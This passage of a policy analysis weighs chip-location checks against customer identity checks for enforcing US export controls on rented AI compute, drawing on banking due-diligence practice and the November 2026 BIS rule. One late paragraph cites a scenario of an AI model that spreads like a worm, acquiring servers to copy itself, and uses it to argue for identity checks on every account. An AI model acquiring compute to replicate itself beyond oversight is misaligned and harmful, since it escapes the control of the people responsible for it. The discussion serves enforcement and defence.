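A correct location result could even do harm by steering inspectors away from a site. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. An agency with few inspectors would sensibly send them to places where chips had gone missing. If all 1,024 chips in the Malaysian cluster answered the location check every day, the site would be a low priority for inspection, even if D were using all of them.

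The International Atomic Energy Agency once made a similar mistake. Avellar and Grunewald recall that it relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use a broader range of information about each country. Their warning is about relying on inspections alone, but it applies equally well to location checks.

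The location result is still useful. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China, after which the shell company disappears. If a customer check accepted the shell company, that failure is permanent, but a location check could still show that the chips were no longer responding from Malaysia.

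### Can law and contracts repair identity checks?

Identity checks fail in rental chains partly because nobody has required the intermediaries to carry them out. Governments and chip owners can impose that requirement. The November rule is a first step, and The National Law Review summarizes it as telling chip sellers to "know thy customer's customer".

Resale weakens identity checks more than location checks, but more of the damage to identity checks can be repaired. In the Malaysian example, A could require B to name the new company before subletting or selling its lease, and to put the same condition in its contract with C. If everyone were honest, A would then learn about E and D without any new technology. No contract could make a location check based on round-trip time identify the user.

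The repair works less well against dishonest companies, which are the most important ones to catch. Besides shell companies and divided workloads, Tan mentions virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address. A clause in A's lease would let A punish B for a false answer, but it wouldn't help A detect one.

Legal wording can also leave gaps. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only infrastructure as a service, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. If C gave D a managed platform for training models instead of direct access to the servers, C's service might fall outside the bill. IAPS recommends extending the definition to such platforms. Otherwise an intermediary could avoid the law by adding some software to what it rents out.

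### Location checks need cooperation too

Running a location check depends on contracts, even though the physical measurement does not. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to start the measurement. For the Malaysian cluster, the request would probably go from the chip seller to A, which might need C to keep the necessary software running. The request may therefore pass along much the same chain as information about D.

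When C doesn't cooperate, A is still more likely to notice with a location check than with an identity check. If C lies about D, A receives a name that looks like any other, and the lie can go unnoticed for years. If C blocks the location check, A gets no response from the 128 servers and knows at once that something is wrong.

Resale can erode this advantage. Suppose that under a single long lease, one of the 128 servers is normally out of contact on any given day. After C lists them on a marketplace, renters often erase the disks, so 20 are normally out of contact. If someone then steals three servers, the number rises to 23, which could easily be mistaken for a day with more rentals than usual. The location check's answers are still correct, but it gets fewer of them, and a missing answer is weaker evidence that a server has been moved. A could avoid much of this problem by keeping the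 software out of renters' reach or by counting the servers occasionally.

Both checks can fail on an open peer-to-peer marketplace. If A sold its servers to 40 small owners who listed them separately, there might be hundreds of renters and no central record of where the machines had gone. Some owners might never install the location software. D could then hide among the renters, and a missing server might have been stolen, resold or switched off. But with about three servers per owner, D could not easily reassemble its earlier, tightly connected cluster. This exception to the general comparison therefore matters less for large training runs than for smaller jobs.

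### Does harder smuggling push demand into renting?

Even accurate location checks could increase the burden on identity checks. When smuggling becomes harder, some companies that would have bought smuggled chips may rent chips abroad instead. Cloud providers would then have more customers to investigate, even though there would be fewer smuggled chips for location checks to find.

Suppose that companies from restricted countries obtain 100 units of advanced computing power, 80 from smuggled chips and 20 from rented ones. A location system that detects 90 percent of smuggled chips would find 72 units. If the mix shifts to 30 smuggled and 70 rented, the same system, still detecting 90 percent, would find only 27, and identity checks would have to deal with 70 units instead of 20. The location system would have deterred some smuggling, but the companies would still have 100 units.

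There is some evidence of such a shift. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had introduced a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia. According to Nair's summary of that report for Reuters, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, more than half of the previous customers failed the initial review, though they could reapply. Nvidia staff were visiting data centres, checking contracts and interviewing end users. Tom's Hardware, also drawing on the Financial Times, later reported that the list had encouraged more Chinese groups to lease chips instead of using other routes, including smuggling.

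This is weak evidence for a causal claim. Reuters could not immediately verify the original report, which relied on three unnamed people, and Nair's summary doesn't mention a shift to renting. The list also doesn't isolate the effect of better location checks, since interviewing end users is a form of identity check. Many of the companies Nvidia removed were neoclouds, so removing them may have made chips harder to rent as well as to smuggle.

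Chinese companies had other reasons to rent. As The National Law Review points out, there was little point in smuggling while renting appeared to be legal. Renting was also well established before the list. Tan mentions a November 2025 report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent's $1.2 billion deal the following month for 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. According to Tom's Hardware, China's supply of domestic AI chips could reach 3.5 million in 2026, against demand of well over 5 million. Such a shortage could have increased both renting and smuggling.

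Smuggling chips and renting them abroad can also support each other, so more renting would not necessarily mean less smuggling. Heim and Egan warned that Chinese developers might send smaller computing jobs abroad to free their domestic chips for training. For example, a company with smuggled chips in Shanghai could train a model on them and rent chips in Malaysia to run it for customers.

Estimates of how much computing power China gets through smuggling and renting don't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase their access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent. The 660,000 and 670,000 figures are close, but the estimates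 use different baselines. Epoch AI's median is about a third of China's total, implying a total of roughly 2 million, while IAPS's percentage implies about 1.1 million before the rented chips are added. The figures suggest that both routes are large, but they don't show whether one has replaced the other.

The most defensible version of the substitution argument is that a control on one route will probably send some demand to another, because companies choose between routes partly by cost and risk. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips. The November rule has made that path harder, so some companies may now return to smuggling.

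Others may turn to data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 doesn't cover. Tan warned before the rule came out that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. He thinks Chinese companies have probably avoided American sites because the US government can gather intelligence there more easily, but they may accept that risk if they have fewer alternatives. If a Chinese company rented H100s in Texas, a location check would confirm that the chips had never left the country, and only a provider that knew its customers could tell who was using them.

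## What would make a check reach the actual user?

In the Malaysian example, a chip owner leased 1,024 H100s to a neocloud. The neocloud subleased them to another company, which let a Chinese client use them. The owner's customer file covered only the neocloud. For the owner to learn about the client, someone further down the chain has to name it, or other evidence has to reveal it. Several possible remedies come from banking, where governments have long tried to find out whose money is moving through an account in someone else's name.

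### Contracts that pass the duty down

The chip owner can put a pass-down duty in its lease, requiring the neocloud to verify any subtenant before giving it logins, tell the owner the result, and put the same terms in the sublease. The subtenant would then have to verify the Chinese client. This addresses the simplest failure in a rental chain, in which each company checks only the customer that pays it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that data centres may have to amend their leases to get this kind of information, and that their customers may have to amend their own terms of service.

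The owner also needs a way to verify what it is told. Katten's recommended clauses include rights to audit, suspend and terminate, but an audit of the neocloud would probably reveal only the subtenant. The owner has no contract with the subtenant and normally no right to see its records, so the lease would have to require the neocloud to secure that right for the owner in every sublease.

A threat to suspend individual servers may be more believable than a threat to terminate the whole lease. Termination would cost the owner about $1.3 million a month in rent, even at the low marketplace price of $1.74 per chip-hour, and would cut off any honest customers who shared the cluster. If the owner could shut down only the servers whose user it couldn't identify, it would have less reason to ignore the problem.

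Lenders could also press data centres to check their subtenants. Katten advises data centre lenders to examine export compliance before lending and to count more events as a default. A data centre that ignored a suspicious subtenant could then lose its loan. The lender isn't neutral, because it also depends on the rent, but it would probably lose more if BIS cut off the data centre's chip supply than if one sublease ended early.

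Intermediaries would pay most of the cost of these checks, and small ones would struggle most, because checking a customer that rents eight chips can take as much work as checking one that rents 800. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Compute providers have far fewer customers and would spend far less, but a reseller with five employees can't easily hire a compliance department.

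Companies could save money by sharing customer checks. On 17 November 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules, proposed letting banks obtain ownership information from third parties, provided the customer certifies that it is accurate. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), banks would also not have to repeat the ownership check whenever an existing customer opened another account. In a rental chain, one specialist firm could verify the Chinese client for everyone. But if the specialist accepted false papers, the subtenant, the neocloud and the owner would be misled too, with no independent checks to catch the error.

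### How well do such duties work in banking?

Banks face the hidden subtenant problem with "nested" correspondent accounts. A foreign bank with no branch in New York may keep an account at a bank there so its customers can pay in dollars. If it lets another foreign bank send payments through the same account, the New York bank ends up serving people two steps beyond its own customer. The New York bank has no records on those people, so it has to ask the foreign bank who else is using the account, and restrict or close the account if the answers are poor. A chip owner with audit and termination rights would be in much the same position.

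Both depend on the company in the middle asking its customers honest questions. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms in a similar position do so in *Global Shell Games*. They emailed corporate service providers, firms that set up companies for clients, and asked for shell companies whose real owners nobody could trace, which international standards prohibit. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries.

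The researchers posed as 21 fictitious customers, according to IFC Review's *Global Shell Games*. Some were low-risk, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. This let the researchers see whether providers took more care when a request looked dangerous.

In a related experiment, *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues emailed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and randomly varied whether the emails mentioned international law, penalties or proper conduct. They found a substantial number of firms willing to break the rules. Firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD complied significantly less than firms in developing countries.

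After *Global Shell Games*, the same researchers approached thousands of banks and other intermediaries. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that these institutions were also still accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime.

The experiments are a better guide to small resellers and online marketplaces than to large leases, because a shell company is cheap and can be sold to a stranger by email, whereas a reseller with 1,000 chips to rent will usually negotiate. The experiments may also have missed some checks, since a provider that replies encouragingly to an email might ask for documents later. Still, the result for rich countries is a reason not to assume that an intermediary in a country friendly to the United States will be careful.

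A government could run the same kind of test on compute resellers. BIS could have people pose as a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, ask 200 resellers for 800 H100s each, and count how many asked about ownership. If it repeated the test every year, it could see whether a new rule had changed that number. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) took this approach to shell companies, comparing repeated rounds of the email experiment with a record of how countries' rules had changed.

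The main objection to pass-down duties is that a dishonest subtenant will lie. Undercover tests would make lying riskier, and so would paying informants. Even if the subtenant keeps its client's name out of every document the owner sees, some of its staff will know who logs in and who pays. Egan and Heim point out that a US law of December 2022 increased the rewards for successful tips about money laundering.

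### Identity data that travels with each resale

Even if the subtenant checks its client properly, the result may never reach the chip owner. Banks have a separate rule for passing names along, the "travel rule", which requires identifying information to accompany a payment through the institutions that handle it. It comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

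A compute version would attach a record to each lease and sublease. The record might give the user's legal name, its ultimate parent, where that parent is headquartered, the number and type of chips, and the dates. The owner would switch on the servers only after receiving the record. This would deal with names lost through carelessness, because the owner would notice a missing name before anyone started work, but it would do much less about false names.

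Nvidia's condition that 51 percent of an operator's business come from non-Chinese companies already depends on information of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* calls the condition's effect unclear. An operator that rented all its compute to one Singapore neocloud could report that 100 percent of its business was non-Chinese, even if every user of that neocloud had a Chinese parent company.

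The travel rule's record is mixed. In July 2026 FATF reported that 83 percent of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed laws to apply the rule to virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, up from 73 percent in 2025. These percentages don't measure how many transfers carried the right names. According to The Tribune's *FATF warns criminals exploiting gaps in virtual asset regulation* (2026), many jurisdictions had yet to turn their laws into effective supervision and were struggling with offshore companies and decentralised platforms.

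Changes to the rule for ordinary payments are also slow. FATF agreed a stricter version in June 2025 but expects countries to implement it only by the end of 2030, according to *FATF Consultation on Payment Transparency Guidance* (2026). The United States has been reluctant to expand its own requirements. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that in November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to extend them to much smaller cross-border transactions and to cryptocurrency. If a compute version of the rule took as long as FATF's revision, many data centres would have replaced today's chips before it took effect.

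However, large compute leases should be easier to cover than payments, because there are far fewer of them and the parties usually negotiate for long enough to fill in a form. Marketplace rentals, which can start within minutes and last a few hours, are more like payments. Unlike a payment, which happens once, a leased cluster can change users every month, and someone would have to update the record each time.

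Intermediaries would object to showing their customer lists to potential competitors, and passing along a record of beneficial owners could expose people's home addresses and dates of birth to several companies. One answer is for the subtenant to send the full details to a verification company, and for the chip owner to see only a reference number, the country of the ultimate parent and the number of chips. The chip owner could then decide whether it needed a licence without learning the client's name. BIS would have to accept the verification company's certificate as an adequate customer check, and investigators would need a legal way to obtain the client's name.

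Honest renters may also be unable to supply every detail. *Getting the Financial Action Task Force's Travel Rule Right* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that the revised rule could restrict access to the financial system. It mentions missing information and addresses in remote areas as problems that FATF's guidance has to solve. A company that rents chips will usually have a registered address, but an individual on a peer-to-peer marketplace may be able to provide less.

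Customers who dislike the questions could go to providers outside US reach, but the US government has some influence over those providers because they still want American chips. BIS is considering a lower status in the export-control system and Entity List placement for countries and companies that evade its November rule, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). FATF applies similar pressure by listing countries with weak safeguards and calling on its members to check businesses from those countries more carefully. These threats have little effect on a provider that can use Chinese chips.

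### Adding up one group's rentals

A travelling record shows each provider who is using its own chips. It doesn't show what the same user rents elsewhere. Suppose the Chinese client rents 300 H100s openly from each of four unrelated providers. Each provider supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well below the 12 million threshold, and has no reason to worry. The client's total is

*4 × 300 × 15,832 ≈ 19.0 million TPP*

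A registry could find this total. Each provider would report the customer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, and the dates, and the registry would add up the entries for each parent. This is meant to detect customers that spread their demand over several sellers.

The registry would need to avoid counting the same chips more than once. In the Malaysian chain, the owner would report renting 1,024 chips to the neocloud, the neocloud would report renting them to the subtenant, and the subtenant would report renting them to the client. Adding up these reports would give 3,072 chips. If every report included the chips' serial numbers, the registry could follow each chip to the last company in the chain and count it once.

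Serial numbers would also make a failure to report easier to notice. If the subtenant reported nothing, the registry would list it as the final user of 1,024 H100s. That might be plausible for a company that develops AI models but much less so for a whisky importer, and an official could ask what the chips were for.

The sum is accurate only if the registry attributes every rental to the right customer. If the client rents through shell companies with no recorded link to each other, the registry will treat them as different customers. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested for comparing customer lists, has the same weakness because it can't match one customer listed under two names. Providers would also have to compare other details, such as beneficial owners or payment accounts.

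Providers would bear the cost of reporting, and a government would have to run the registry. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build up the necessary staff and expertise. For comparison, they put FinCEN's 2024 budget at $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. A compute registry would handle far fewer reports than FinCEN does, though its staff would need to understand AI hardware.

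Antitrust law is less of an obstacle if providers report to a government agency instead of to each other. Egan and Heim also asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may lawfully share. But a central registry would be a valuable target for spies. For example, a competitor who learned from it that a developer had doubled its computing power in March might correctly guess that a new model was on the way. Governments that host data centres may also refuse to let a US agency hold such information about their companies.

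The registry could reduce both risks by covering only customers with a known parent in a restricted country. It would then hold no information about most developers, but it would miss every user that had concealed a parent in such a country. A compromise would be to also cover any tenant that rents a large number of chips and can't show that it uses them itself.

### Tying a chip to a named tenant

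Location attestation doesn't identify a chip's user, but in principle someone could add a name to the same measurement.

One possible design adds a second signature, from the neocloud. A verification company would check the neocloud's identity and give it a secret key, and the chip owner would register which servers the neocloud had leased. When a landmark server sent its challenge, the chip would sign it as before, and the neocloud would sign it too. A valid reply would show that a particular chip was in Malaysia and that whoever held the neocloud's key had taken part in the check.

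This would help most with outdated records. In one version of the Malaysian example, the neocloud sold its lease to another neocloud without telling the owner. The buyer wouldn't have the seller's key, so the next check would fail until somebody registered the sale. The register would also show whom to ask when a chip stopped responding.

The check would help much less against deliberate concealment, because companies can lend keys. The subtenant could run a small program to sign every challenge while its Chinese client used the machines. The check would identify a company that had accepted responsibility for the chips, which would be useful in an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the company was using them.

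The chip owner would have to maintain the register, and someone would have to develop the software. Tenants might fear that the register would reveal which developer had which cluster. But the landmark servers could use a lease number instead of a name, while the verification company kept the name and released it only in response to a legal request.

### Can a provider recognise the work?

A provider can also compare what a customer says with how the chips behave, using the non-confidential information described in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A large training run tends to keep all the chips busy for days or weeks, while inference for the public usually rises and falls with demand.

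If the subtenant claims to run a chatbot for Malaysian shoppers, but the cluster runs at a steady rate day and night with heavy traffic between all 128 servers, the owner has grounds to question the claim. A sudden change in the pattern partway through a lease might mean that someone new is using the chips.

Workload classification can expose a false description of the work or prompt a provider to check a customer again. It can't identify the user, since a Chinese company and a Malaysian one training similar models would produce similar readings. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference, because reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference.

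Before a provider acted on the results, it would need to know the error rate, especially for customers who disguise their work. Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when most customers are honest. Say that a provider has 1,000 tenants and 20 have lied about what they are doing. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the liars and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce

*20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.05 = 18 + 49 = 67 flags*

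Only 27 percent of the flags would be correct. The provider could reasonably ask all 67 customers for an explanation, but it couldn't justify cutting them off. A customer who knew about the test could also vary the load or mix different jobs, with some loss of efficiency.

The measurements would cost little, because providers already collect much of the data for billing and maintenance. Most of the expense would come from following up flags. Customers may object to surveillance, though the method doesn't require a provider to read their code or data. Egan and Heim expected industry to react strongly to any method that did, and recalled the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple to help it get around Apple's own security. A provider could reassure customers by storing only summary readings and deleting them after a fixed period.

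### Sparing small renters

All these measures would be a nuisance for someone who rents a single server for an afternoon. A size threshold would exempt such customers and the small clouds that mainly serve them. But with any exemption, dishonest customers would know how small to keep their orders.

The table shows how many accounts a customer would need to rent 758 H100s, just over the BIS threshold, without any account exceeding the exemption. The monthly cost assumes continuous use at $1.74 per chip-hour.

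| Largest rental exempt from the check | Monthly cost of a rental that size | Accounts needed for 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | $635,000 | 2 |
| 256 H100s | $325,000 | 3 |
| 64 H100s | $81,000 | 12 |
| 8 H100s | $10,000 | 95 |

A low threshold would still spare most people, while a high one gives almost no protection against splitting. The average Vast.ai customer apparently spends less than $300 a month, so even an exemption for up to eight H100s would cover nearly all ordinary users of such a marketplace. Start-ups that rent a few servers full-time would be more affected. A provider could ask them only for a company name, ownership details and a short statement of purpose, and investigate more closely only for much larger orders.

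A limit set in TPP would avoid problems that arise with limits set in money or number of chips. RUSI notes that where exchange rates are volatile, the same payment can move above or below FATF's threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros within days. Rental prices also change, so a limit in money would exempt more chips whenever prices fell. A limit on the number of chips would exempt more computing power as hardware improved, since eight of Nvidia's B300s provide as much TPP as 27 H100s. Governments would still have to review a TPP limit as faster chips became common. Egan and Heim recommended regular reviews of their own threshold for similar reasons.

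A determined company could open 95 accounts without much difficulty. Banking law deals with similar evasion partly by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. A similar offence for compute would let prosecutors act against a customer that opened 95 accounts to avoid a check, even though each account was exempt. Providers would still have to notice that the accounts belonged to the same customer, for example from a shared payment method or internet address.

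In a footnote, Egan and Heim also consider an AI model that acts like a computer worm, acquiring computing power to copy itself, and they want providers to verify that a legitimate legal entity is behind the account. Checks that apply only above a threshold for large training runs, like the one they proposed, could miss such a model because it might need only a few servers at first. A simple identity check on every account would be more useful here than a thorough investigation of the largest customers.

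### What does the November rule already include?

The November 2026 rule contains parts of several of these remedies, mostly in the dealings between chip sellers and data centres.

| Remedy | What the rule includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-down duties | Sellers must obtain information about a data centre's customer checks, and an unanswered question counts against them | An express duty on tenants to check subtenants, and any requirement for audit or termination clauses |
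| Travelling identity data | A written notice to recipients of hardware; reports to BIS on users of exempt recommender systems | A record of the user with each sublease |
| Adding up rentals | A combined count across linked data centres | Unconnected sites and a registry; a clear answer on separate customers |
| Technical evidence | Nothing specific | Location attestation, which the Chip Security Act might bring in, and workload classification |
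| Size threshold | 12 million TPP | A lower threshold for reporting without a licence |

The recommender exception leaves a gap in what BIS will know. BIS will receive reports on recommender-system customers, and presumably licence applications for other large ones. But a Chinese company that rents 300 H100s from each of four unconnected providers to train a language model needs no licence under section 744.24 and appears in no such report. BIS could narrow this gap by requiring the recommender-system report for every restricted-country customer above a much lower threshold. To refuse the four rentals, it would also have to change the licence test.

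To reach hidden subtenants, BIS could extend its presumption against sellers whose data-centre customers won't explain their checks. The National Law Review describes the rule's customer checks as running "two layers deep". If the presumption applied one layer further down, a data centre whose tenant refused to say who used the chips would have to resolve the matter or get a licence. In the Malaysian example, the owner would then have to ask the neocloud about its subtenant, and the neocloud would have to ask the subtenant about its client.

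Neoclouds would object that they have thousands of small customers and that the chip owner might poach those customers. Exempting small rentals would resolve most of the first objection, and sealing the records would resolve most of the second. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, which identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for companies to raise.
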